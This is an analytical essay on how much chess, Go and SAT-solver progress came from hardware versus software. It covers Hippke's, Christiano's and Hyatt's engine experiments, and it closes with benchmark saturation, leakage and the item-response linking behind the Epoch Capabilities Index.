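In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Michael Hippke started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302, which he matched to 17.5 million nodes per move, and repeatedly halved the computation. After twelve halvings, the engine had 4,300 nodes per move and a rating of 1903. The rating fell by an average of 24 points per halving over the first four halvings, 101 over the next four and 225 over the last four.

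The first halving of thinking time lowered the rating by only 14 points, in a 100-game match where one side had 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other had 45. Hippke took this as a sign of diminishing returns, but 14 points corresponds to a score of 52%, and Heinz's formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore −55 to +84 rating points. This range is too wide if many games were drawn, because the formula counts each draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the variation in scores. If 70% of the games were drawn, the range would be about −23 to +51. That still includes zero, so the match does not establish that doubling the time helped at all. At that draw rate, measuring the gain to within 5 points either way would take about 5,500 games.

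Sampling error probably does not explain the whole difference. Hippke's first four halvings lowered the rating by 97 points in total, while Houdini gained 318 over nearly the same range of nodes. If each of his four matches had 100 games, the upper end of the range for his total is only about 233 points, even with the wider formula.

The value of a doubling surely depends on the engine, as Hippke concluded, but Hippke's estimates at the highest compute levels are probably too low. In *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 gained 83 to 94 points per doubling at similar time limits. It still gained about 45 to 50 when the slower side had between 5 and 20 minutes, though from only 100 or 200 games at each limit. Differences in hardware could explain some of the gap between the two sets of results.

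At lower levels of compute, successive halvings reduced playing strength by 175, 86 and 277 points. Hippke had raised the number of games to 1,000 by then, which leaves an error of roughly 25 points either way, so chance alone can't explain such large swings. One possible cause is imprecise timing. His example machine examined 7.8 million nodes per second, so a search of 68,000 nodes would last 9 milliseconds. If he shortened the time that far, small delays in starting and stopping a search would matter. Laskos avoided this risk by limiting nodes instead of time.

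### Why self-matches exaggerate

Self-matches tend to give larger rating differences than games against a range of other engines. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the two for successive versions of Stockfish. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3. On CCRL, where both had played many other engines, the difference was 379 points.

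A likely reason is that two versions of one engine evaluate positions in much the same way. The one that searches deeper finds what the other finds and a little more, and this small advantage decides many games. Against an unrelated engine, both versions may evaluate the same positions wrongly, and a deeper search does not always correct the error.

The ratio 379/631, or 0.6, comes from changes in the program, not in its search, so multiplying self-match figures by it may not give the right correction for a doubling of nodes. Hippke's ladder starts from a CCRL rating and subtracts self-match differences, so if those differences are exaggerated, the ratings at the bottom of the ladder are too low.

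A better estimate would come from one program playing a mixed field on two machines. The Swedish list has roughly this comparison for Hiarcs 8.0, which gained 80 points between the 450 MHz and 1,200 MHz machines. That is about 57 points per doubling of clock speed, although the two processors also differed in how much work they did per cycle. Grace found a similar figure in forum folklore, where doubling a processor's speed was said to be worth 60 points and doubling the number of processors 40.

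Rating lists with different time limits can't show how much playing strength a doubling of compute adds, because every engine on the slower list gets the extra time. *Experiments* compares the CEGT ratings of Stockfish 9 at 4 and 20 minutes for 40 moves. Its rating is only 5 points higher on the slower list, but its opponents there also have five times as much time. The comparison can show which engines benefit more than their rivals, but only if the two lists' scales agree. Alfil 15.4 rose by 122 points and Shredder 13 fell by 31, although Shredder surely did not play worse with more time.

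### Draws at the top

The last columns of the Houdini table show a second distortion. Between the tenth doubling and the thirteenth, the gain fell from 93 points to 68, mostly because the share of draws rose. The number of wins per loss barely changed, from 4.1 to 3.9.

Without the draws, the benefit of a doubling falls by less than half over the whole table, from 416 points in the first match (11 wins per loss) to 234 in the last (3.9 wins per loss). With the draws included, it falls by more than three quarters.

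Neither way of counting is right for every purpose. If chess is a draw with best play, a better search often cannot turn a draw into a win, so the extra draws reflect a real limit on what compute can achieve. But the compression of rating gains matters a great deal when comparing better programming with faster hardware. A programming improvement that would have added 100 points among weak engines may add only 30 among strong ones, and the gain from doubling the nodes searched shrinks in the same way. An analyst should therefore compare the two gains at the same level of play and the same time limit.

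Draws severely compress rating differences in the strongest matches. *Experiments* reports that 89% of about 400 games from five TCEC finals, played on powerful machines with long time limits, were draws. At that rate, an engine that won all the other games would score 55.5%, a lead of only 38 Elo points. One programmer predicted in *Elo points gain from doubling time* that the top ratings would bunch together for this reason and that chess would become like checkers, in which most games are draws.

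### Go

Go is a useful test of whether draws alone cause diminishing returns, because its games almost never end in draws. The points that White receives for moving second usually include a half, so the scores can't be equal. If draws were the only cause, Go programs would not have diminishing returns.

In the 2008 study of MoGo and FatMan, both programs gained about 100 points per doubling of playouts, though the gain shrank as the number of playouts grew. MoGo's 16-fold advantage is for the study's lowest level, and would hold at higher levels only if both programs gained equally from every doubling.

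Grace also reproduces a curve for the program Pachi from a 2011 paper by Baudiš and Gailly. They increased Pachi's playouts per move and measured its rating against a different Go program, which avoids the exaggeration specific to self-matches. The gain per doubling again declined. In the middle of the range, Grace estimates that a sixfold increase in speed added around 260 points, or 100 per doubling. Newborn's figure for early chess programs is the same, but this is a coincidence, since the games and rating pools differ.

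### Trading training for search

Doubling a classical engine's compute doubles how much it can search. Engines built on neural networks can also use extra compute for training, which can partly substitute for search, and vice versa.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns and chooses moves. Its network starts with random settings and learns from games the program plays against itself. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search simulates many continuations. At each step it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability from the network and that have led to good positions. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

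Because the network assigns probabilities to moves, the program can play without searching by taking the most probable move. DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* tested this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. With search and 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Its network alone had a rating of 3,055, so search added 2,130 points.

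The lower figure is within 90 points of the 3,144 rating that AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, received in the same tests. AlphaGo Fan used a large search on 176 graphics processors, while the later network evaluated only the current position. As with KataGo, much of the computation had moved into training, which a count of nodes per move leaves out.

Search also has diminishing returns in neural engines. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]* reported that one network of Leela Chess Zero gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. Another user asked why Leela then played badly in TCEC, where it usually examined more than 800,000. Both observations can be true, because an engine can stop gaining from more search while it is still weaker than its opponents. But detecting a gain of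 1 point takes many thousands of games, so the result is best read as evidence of a very small gain, not a precise estimate of its size.

Neural engines are at a disadvantage on slow machines. Hippke estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) that Leela could reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but that Stockfish 8 needed roughly half as much compute to reach the same rating. Some older computers could not run a large network at all. So how much a neural engine gains from faster hardware depends on the size of its network as well as the number of nodes it searches.

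In his 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones directly measured the trade-off between training and search. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons and draws are impossible. Because small boards need little compute, he could train many AlphaZero-style programs with different amounts of compute and test each with different amounts of search.

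Until the programs approached perfect play, one trained with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, a lead of 120 Elo points. Jones also found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single node. At that rate, doubling the training compute reduces the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 2.3.

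Training a program more so that it can search less saves compute overall only if the program plays enough moves. Suppose training it takes as much compute as a million of its moves. Training it ten times as much adds the equivalent of another nine million of those moves, and each later move then takes one fifteenth of the compute it did before. The total compute is lower after about 9.6 million moves. For a program that will play only a few tournaments, more search reaches the same rating with less compute.

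## Running old and new programs on old and new hardware

A crossed comparison tests an old program and a new one on both old and new amounts of compute. The history of a rating list usually contains only two of the four results, the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one. The other two show the effect of changing only the program or only the machine.

### Christiano's two matches

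In 2021 Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing version of this test. His proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, attributes progress to better software, bigger computers and software better adapted to bigger computers.

Christiano proposed two matches. In one, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and the tester cuts the new engine's compute until it can only just beat the old one. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. He imagined that the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware's compute in the first match, and the old engine 10,000 times the new hardware's compute in the second. The compute-equivalent gain would then be 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one, and the extra factor of 100 would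 measure adaptation.

The lower figure measures progress on the task the old engine's programmers faced, which was to play well on very small computers. It may understate what better programming can achieve on those computers, because few people still write engines for them. The higher figure partly reflects the old engine's failure to make good use of a search far larger than its programmers ever ran.

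"Adaptation" is a slightly misleading name for the difference, because it measures how much more the new method benefits from scale, for whatever reason. In the earlier example of two searches that differ in how fast their nodes multiply, the gain grew from 729 at six plies to 59,049 at ten. Christiano's two matches would show adaptation worth a factor of 81, although nobody had tuned either search for a bigger machine.

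Christiano suggested that the old engine be the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship. He wanted testers to match the old computer's memory, use one processor, align the time limits and check the result against a third engine. In the discussion that followed, Hippke proposed rating a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine on a PC from each year. Christiano asked for full curves of rating against nodes per move, which would show the gain from better software at every level of compute.

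### New software on an old machine

Hippke had already tested part of this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He ran about 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, limiting the nodes searched to imitate slower computers. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would play at Garry Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850, on a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

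A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke revised the date using measured Stockfish speeds instead of speeds converted from general processor benchmarks. He found that Stockfish would reach Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the lead was about ten years, down from about fifteen in the earlier chart. The revised date is still approximate, because Hippke gives an error of "a factor of a few" in matching node counts to years before 2000. He also held memory constant, which makes the old machines look stronger than they were, and the ratings of engines and humans come from different pools.

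Newer programs' lead over older ones shrank on the slowest computers. Hippke attributed this to how little any program can do with so little compute. The smaller lead fits Christiano's expectation that newer methods gain more at larger scales.

Hippke later gave Christiano graphs comparing Fritz with Stockfish 8. Christiano used them to estimate that modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's compute by a factor of well over 1,000. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the progress can be compared on a log scale, which puts software's share at 36% at most. Christiano thought software mattered far more at the 2015 level of play, because the old programs could hardly reach that level with any amount of compute.

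### Old software on a new machine

Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. He chose a good home processor from each year. The 2013 processor ran Stockfish at 10 million nodes per second and the 2021 processor at 78 million, about eight times as fast. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to match it. With eight times as much, it closed the gap by 189 rating points.

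He compared those 189 points with the gap between the versions, which is 379 points on CCRL and 631 in the developers' own matches, and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress. But both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they include only the software gain. The total improvement is the hardware gain plus the software gain, which is 568 points (189 + 379) using CCRL's figure and 820 using the developers'. Hardware's share is 33% of the first total and 23% of the second.

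The compute factors give a different split. New hardware multiplied the compute by 8, and the new software was worth a factor of 32, so together they were worth 256. In doublings, that is three from hardware and five from software:

software's share = log 32 / (log 8 + log 32) = 5/8 = 62.5%

A split in Elo would agree with this only if every doubling added the same number of points. If three doublings add 189 points, five would add 315 at the same rate, or less with diminishing returns. But five doublings made the versions equal, so they should have closed the whole gap of 379 or 631 points. The mismatch probably arises because Hippke's gain comes from fast games between two versions of one engine, while the gaps come from games against other opponents or at other time limits. Small samples may also contribute, as he considered 100 games enough for a useful estimate. The factor of 32 doesn't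 depend on a rating scale, because it requires only an even score between the two programs.

At Christiano's request, Hippke also reduced Stockfish 13's compute until it matched Stockfish 3. The two were level when Stockfish 3 searched 10 million nodes per move and Stockfish 13 searched 375,000, a factor of about 27. This is close to 32 and shows no sign of adaptation. However, Hippke played only ten games, and programmers had written both versions for computers that search millions of nodes per second.

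### Rebel against Stockfish

When the programs are further apart in age, it takes more games to measure the difference in strength. Before he compared the two Stockfish versions, Hippke had tried Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Losing every game doesn't show whether a program is 1,000 points weaker or 2,000, so he later rented a larger computer and ran a longer match against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and won none, from which he estimated a gap of 941 ± 63 points.

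| | Pentium 90 | Modern Xeon |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 (SSDF, 1996) | 2689 (3630 − 941) |
| Stockfish 13 | not tested | 3630 (CCRL) |

Rebel's rating rose by 274 points on the new machine. The new program on the new machine was rated 1,215 points above the old program on the old one, so Hippke credited hardware with 23% of the progress and software with 77%.

The 274-point hardware gain depends on two unconnected rating lists, SSDF and CCRL. Any offset between their scales affects only the hardware gain, because the software gain comes from the match. For example, SSDF lowered all its ratings by 100 points in 2000, after publishing Rebel's rating of 2415. Applying that cut to Rebel raises the hardware gain to 374 points out of a total of 1,315, or 28%. The offset would have to be 667 points for hardware to account for half the total.

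The hardware gain is calculated by subtracting 941 from 1,215, so it also has the match's full margin of error. With a margin of 63 points, the gain is between 211 and 337 points, or 17 to 28% of the total. This range may still be too narrow, because there were 18 draws but the same underlying rate could easily have produced 11 or 28. The hardware share would then range from about 16 to 30%.

Years earlier, in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, a programmer named Don had described a remedy for such lopsided matches. He used "bridge" players, engines of intermediate strength that give both sides opponents they can sometimes beat. In the same thread, michiguel compared the problem to measuring a building one storey at a time. Bridges reduce the sampling error, but the Stockfish 9 matches described earlier suggest that the differences measured in small steps can add up to more than the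 difference measured directly.

A larger problem is the thinking time. Hippke himself asked whether 274 points were too few for 200 times the compute, and he put the shortfall down to diminishing returns. The factor of 200 is about right for the speed of the chips. His measurement of 6,200 nodes per second for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium implies about 7,400 at 90 MHz, and one core of the Xeon managed 1.5 million. But SSDF gives a program three minutes per move, and Rebel had only about two seconds in the match. With a machine 200 times faster and about 86 times less thinking time, its compute had little more than doubled. (Hippke gives 17.5 million nodes per move for the new match, while his speed and time limit imply about 3 million. Even the larger number would be only a 13-fold increase.)

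Most of the hardware improvement went into playing faster games, so the 274 points can't be used to measure that improvement. Christiano had asked for comparable time limits to prevent this.

Another of Hippke's tests avoids both the time limits and the joined rating lists. On one laptop, Rebel with 21 seconds per move played about evenly with Stockfish 13 with 0.026 seconds, so the newer program needed about 1/800 of the compute. Compared with a 200-fold increase in chip speed, this gives 9.6 doublings from software and 7.6 from hardware, so software accounts for 56% of the combined gain. This figure holds only for Rebel's level of play on a modern machine. Rebel might need far more than 800 times the compute to match Stockfish 13 at full strength, and nobody has measured how much.

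### Why the order matters

The Rebel match has no result for Stockfish 13 on the Pentium, so an analyst can measure the hardware gain only with the old program and the software gain only on the new machine. An experiment outside chess shows how much this limitation can matter.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested the logic-solving programs called SAT solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems, so each group of three could score at most 600 on each machine.

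| Problems solved by each group | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 158 | 240 |
| Three new solvers | 281 | 573 |

The total gain is 415 problems, and hardware's share of it depends on whether the computer or the solvers are changed first, even though the data and endpoints are the same. Changing the computer first adds 82 problems and then changing the solvers adds 333, so hardware accounts for 20% of the gain. Changing the solvers first adds 123 and then changing the computer adds 292, so hardware accounts for 70%.

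The new computer alone adds 82 problems and the new solvers alone add 123, or 205 in total. Together they add 415, so 210 problems, about half the gain, require both changes. Measuring the changes one after the other attributes those 210 to whichever comes second.

Chess programmers knew this effect from their own work. Don argued that two ways of cutting a search short, null-move pruning and late-move reductions, only helped once the search reached some depth, and asked whether the gain should count as hardware or software. Michiguel replied, "Neither! That is a synergistic effect." Uri Blass disputed the example, saying that both techniques worked at all time limits. Testing each technique at several node counts could settle that dispute, but it would not show how to divide the joint gain between hardware and software.

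One convention is to average the two orders. Writing R(program, machine) for a result,

software's contribution = ½ [R(new, old) − R(old, old)] + ½ [R(new, new) − R(old, new)]

For the SAT solvers, the average contribution of algorithms is ½ × (123 + 333) = 228 problems, or 55%, and that of hardware is 187, or 45%. The two contributions always add up to the total. But no measurement supports dividing the joint gain equally rather than some other way, so the average is most useful alongside both of the original splits.

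With averaging, software's contribution exceeds hardware's by R(new, old) − R(old, new), which here is 281 − 240 = 41 problems. Comparing new software on an old machine with old software on a new machine is therefore enough to show which contributed more on average, but calculating their shares also requires the other two results.

Fichte and colleagues compared new SAT solvers on old hardware with old solvers on new hardware and found a slight advantage for the new solvers. But the two groups tied at 124 problems when a problem counted as solved if any solver in the group had solved it. They concluded that algorithms had been at least as important as hardware, and warned that other solvers or problems might give a different result.

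The results depend on which solvers are compared. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. Of the new solvers, MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but the fewest on the old one (77). If the experiment had used only Grasp and MapleSat19, the new computer alone would have added 3 problems, the new solver alone 4, and the two together 122. Fichte and colleagues suspected that MapleSat19's programmers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware, which would be adaptation in Christiano's sense.

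The design of the test also influenced the split. The new solvers on the new computer solved 95.5% of the problems. Harder problems could have shown a larger advantage for this combination, but many recent competition problems were too large for the 1999 computer. The memory limit also kept the new computer from benefiting from its 128 gigabytes.

Stockfish 13's missing rating on the Pentium can be estimated very roughly. With 20,000 nodes per move, it matched Rebel running on a modern machine, which implies a rating of about 2689. Hippke treated the Pentium as equivalent to about 90,000 nodes per move. His ratings for Stockfish 8 rise by about 370 points between those two node counts, so Stockfish 13 might reach about 3060 on the Pentium. If so, software adds about 645 of the 1,215 points, or 53%, when it changes first, compared with 77% when hardware changes first. The average is 65%. This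 estimate assumes that Stockfish 13 gains as much from the extra nodes as Stockfish 8 and keeps the doubtful starting rating of 2415, so it mainly shows how much the answer could change.

SSDF's games on its 2008 hardware provide a small chess version of the time-leap contest. Blass cited two matches in which Rybka 3, running on the old 1.2 GHz Athlon, played slightly older programs running on the four-core 2.4 GHz machine. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20 to 19 and tied Zappa Mexico II at 20 to 20. Better software roughly offset a nominal eightfold hardware advantage, but each match had only about 40 games, so the margin of error is about 110 Elo points either way.

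### The Crafty estimate

Robert Hyatt tested his own engine and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hippke's. In *Final results*, posted under the name bob, he compared Crafty 10.18, from 1995, with Crafty 23.4, his strongest version at the time. Both played on the same hardware, against the same opponents and from the same starting positions, in two runs of 30,000 games each. The new version was 360 points stronger.

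For the hardware gain, he began with speeds of 20,000 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium and 30 million on a six-core i7. Parallel searches waste some work, so he used a rule for the useful speed-up on N cores:

speed-up = 1 + 0.7 × (N − 1)

Six cores then count as 4.5, and the useful speed is 22.5 million nodes per second, or about 1,100 times the old speed. Hyatt rounded this to 1,024, which is ten doublings. The old version's rating fell by 76 points when he halved its thinking time, and by another 88 when he halved it again. At 80 points per doubling, ten doublings add 800 points. Software therefore accounts for 360 of the total 1,160 points, or 31%.

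In *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, VandeWettering (2014) dates the post to 2010 and accepts the one-third share for Crafty, although he had expected better programming to matter more.

Much of the disagreement between Hyatt and Hippke comes from how many points each assigns to a doubling of chip speed. Hippke's 274 points for 7.6 doublings come to 36 each, less than half of Hyatt's 80. At Hyatt's rate, the same increase in chip speed would be worth about 610 points, and software's share in the Rebel comparison would fall from 77% to 61%. The order of the changes does not explain the disagreement, because both men measured the hardware gain with the old program and the software gain on the new machine.

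The choice of program accounts for some of the rest. A forum member, rbarreira, objected that Crafty's progress did not represent that of chess programs in general. Two versions of Crafty had finished third and fourth in a 1996 championship, but by 2010 Hyatt thought Crafty was 200 to 300 points behind the leader, Rybka. Adding those points to the software gain raises software's share to between 41% and 45%. Hyatt accepted that this narrowed the difference but still thought hardware had contributed more.

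He also counted six processor cores as hardware progress. If the comparison uses one core in each year, speed rises 250-fold, or about eight doublings, and hardware adds 640 points. With this change and the allowance for Rybka, software contributes between 47% and 51%. Hippke's comparison also covers another eleven years, during which engines kept improving.

Hyatt got his 800 points by extrapolating from two halvings to ten. He expected each further halving to lower the rating by more, which would make the true total larger. Another forum member questioned whether the gains were that large, asking how Crafty had beaten grandmasters if it had been more than 1,100 points weaker in 1995. Hyatt answered that it had done so only in very fast games, and conceded that both his gains were probably too large. He thought correcting them would not change their ratio, but he had no measurement to show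 that.

Don concluded from the same test that software had contributed more. Hyatt, posting as bob, disputed this in another thread, *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware. Some results*. With ten doublings of hardware, Don's conclusion would require each doubling to add less than 36 points. Some modern engines gain that little at long time limits, but Hyatt's measurements rule it out for the 1995 Crafty at the speeds he tested.

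### Estimates without the swap

Most historical estimates lack a result for an old program on a new machine and rely on an assumption instead. Grace compared progress in six areas, including chess, Go and SAT solving, and concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, or one third to one half of the total. For chess and Go, she judged the evidence consistent with algorithms and hardware each contributing about half.

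Grace's general method was to subtract an approximate hardware contribution from the overall improvement. Chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year over four decades. If speed doubles every two years and each doubling adds 50 points, hardware and algorithms each supply 25 points a year. If a doubling adds 100 points, hardware accounts for all of the gain. Levy and Newborn matched each extra ply that faster machines made possible from 1978 to 1989 to a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace notes that this would leave roughly no software progress in those eleven years, which she considers implausible.

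Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used regression, which fits a line through many programs at once. For 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, the fitted line is

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(compute)

so tenfold more compute goes with 242 more points. Differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the other 12% to factors such as algorithmic improvements independent of compute. For 104 Go programs, the figures are 246 points and 49%.

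Such a fit does not separate the two causes, because programs improved as computers did and the equation has no term for the date. According to Thompson and colleagues, compute in chess grew about tenfold every seven years. Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 121 points and that better methods add 17 points a year, or about 120 over seven years. A regression on compute alone would then give a slope of about 242 and the same 88%, even though better methods produced about half the gain.

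The slope looks reasonable, since 242 points per tenfold increase is 73 per doubling, close to what Hyatt measured directly for the 1995 Crafty. But Crafty also gained 360 points on unchanged hardware, and the regression does not account separately for gains like that. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments, in which more computing power improved results. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical rise came from it.

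In their conclusion, they describe the contribution of computing power as "implicitly" including the algorithm changes needed to harness it. In Christiano's terms, they count adaptation as part of the effect of compute, whereas in his match at modern strength it counts as part of the effect of software. Part of the gap between an 88% share for hardware and a 77% share for software therefore comes from different definitions of hardware and software.

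### Programs that arrive already trained

Like a count of nodes per move, a swap of machines leaves out the computation that went into training a neural network.

This affects Hippke's figures because both his Stockfish 3 match and his Rebel match used Stockfish 13, and Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network by default since version 12. Christiano had planned to use a version from before Stockfish added the network in 2020. The factors of 32 and 800 therefore include any gain from training the network on modern computers, all of which is counted as software progress. The estimates for the 486 and the 1995 championship avoid this problem because they use Stockfish 8, which has no such network.

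The omission is much larger for KataGo, a Go program that reaches a strong amateur rank with a single playout per move. The commenter who raised that example in Christiano's discussion thought it implausible to train such a network on ordinary processors, let alone on twenty-year-old ones. The commenter attributed KataGo's strength mainly to new hardware that had made large networks practical, since its search methods were old. A match on an old computer would instead make software appear responsible, because the new program would win with very little compute, even though nobody could have produced its network on that machine.

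One correction is to divide the training compute by the number of moves the program will ever play and add the result to the compute for each move. The gain then depends on how widely people use the program, as in the earlier example from Hex. The alternative, which is usual in machine learning, is to retrain the new method with only the compute available to the old developers.

In chess, the distinction between the computation used to run a network and the computation used to train it matters more with each new network. In the announcement of version 18, Stockfish's developers describe a newly designed network and say that the engine is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. A match on a 1990s PC would count the computation the new version uses to run that network, but not the computation used to train it.

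## Comparing scores when the test questions change

A chess engine from 2013 still plays exactly as it did then, so testers can match it against a new engine and work out the difference in strength from the score. Most machine-learning benchmarks, however, stop being informative within a few years, sometimes within months, and researchers replace them with new questions. A score of 60% on the old questions may then reflect very different abilities from 60% on the new ones. To track progress across such a change, researchers need a common scale for both sets of questions.

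### How a test wears out

Test questions usually change because of saturation, when models answer nearly all of them correctly. A test is equally uninformative when its questions are far too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would probably both get almost full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, while the company's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Neither test would show that the later model in the pair is better. Rebel's thousand straight losses to Stockfish 14 were similarly uninformative because Stockfish was far too strong an opponent.

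Test designers can delay saturation by mixing easy and hard questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test covers a wide range of ability but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

Questions can also leak, because language models learn from text on the web. Once someone posts a benchmark's questions and answers there, later models may have been trained on them. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but doesn't always remove it. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark. Even without a leak, developers can make a test less informative by repeatedly choosing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

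Some test questions are faulty, and they distort scores more as models improve. Suppose 42% of a test's questions have faults that prevent any model from getting them marked correct. A model that could solve 10% of the questions if none were faulty then scores about 6%, and a model that could solve 90% scores about 52%. The weak model loses 4 points and the strong one loses 38, so progress seems to stall as models become good.

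### Linking two versions

Examination boards have a similar problem every year because they can't reuse last year's test. They solve it by linking, which puts two versions of a test on one scale. For this, either some of the same people must take both versions, or both versions must include some of the same questions. A statistical model then separates the ability of the test-takers from the difficulty of the questions.

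In the simplest model, a test-taker of ability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

This is the Elo formula in different units. Each question is like an opponent with its own rating, and the test-taker wins by answering correctly. One unit on this scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Chess websites rate puzzles this way, and Epoch AI uses the comparison with Elo to explain its index. Statisticians call these formulas item response models, where an "item" is a question.

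Suppose model X scored 60% on the old version of a test and a later model, Y, scored 55% on the new one. The versions share 200 questions of about equal difficulty. X answered 50% of them correctly and Y answered 65%, which puts Y ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 units, or 108 Elo points, above X. Y is therefore the stronger model despite its lower overall score, and the rest of the new version must be harder than the rest of the old one. Even with 200 shared questions, Y's 15-point lead has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so a handful would be too few for a reliable comparison.

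The method assumes that the common questions measure the same thing in both versions. If 20 of the 200 had leaked and Y had memorised the answers, Y would score 68.5% on the common part and its lead would grow to 135 Elo points. The new questions would also look harder than they are, and every later model that did well on them would get too much credit.

Statisticians check for this by estimating the difficulty of each common question twice, once from each version's results. Apart from chance, all the difficulties should shift by the same amount. If one question's difficulty shifts much more than the others, the question may have leaked, or its wording or marked answer may have changed, so statisticians drop it and calculate the link from the rest. The check can't detect a leak that affected all the common questions equally, because their difficulties would still shift by the same amount.

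Linking two versions of a test by giving both to the same test-takers works better with language models than with people. Once a model is trained, taking the old version doesn't affect its score on the new one, whereas people can remember questions and get tired. However, companies withdraw old models, and a model counts as the same test-taker only if it runs with the same tools and thinking time on both versions.

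### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, extended linking from two versions of one test to dozens of unrelated tests. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number for its general capability. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

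where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The slope reflects how widely the questions of one benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles:

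| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Unlike ECI's formula, Elo's has no separate slope for each benchmark, because it weights every game equally. One ECI point equals about 36 Elo points on ARC-AGI and 14 on WeirdML.

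The formula also accounts for saturation. In June 2026 a newsletter by Doroshenko recorded an ECI of 158.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 160.87 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The formula predicts that they would score 94% and 96% on ARC-AGI, a gap that chance errors on a few puzzles could hide. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 160, it predicts 44% and 55%.

In their paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This was about a fifth of the possible scores, since no model had been tested on every benchmark. A computer program starts all the capabilities and difficulties at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of compute used to train them. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian version, which produces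 a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

The index can compare old and new models only because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks. Suppose the models of 2023 had been tested only on old benchmarks and the models of 2026 only on new ones. Adding 5 to the capability of every new model and to the difficulty of every new benchmark would not change any predicted score, so there would be no way to tell from the data how far apart the two groups were. SSDF similarly used connecting games to link its old and new machines.

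The paper excludes models with fewer than four scores. The current index requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% shows only that the benchmark was much too hard or too easy for that model. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks.

### Zero, unit and moving scores

Even with enough overlap, the index, like Elo, has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper sets both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

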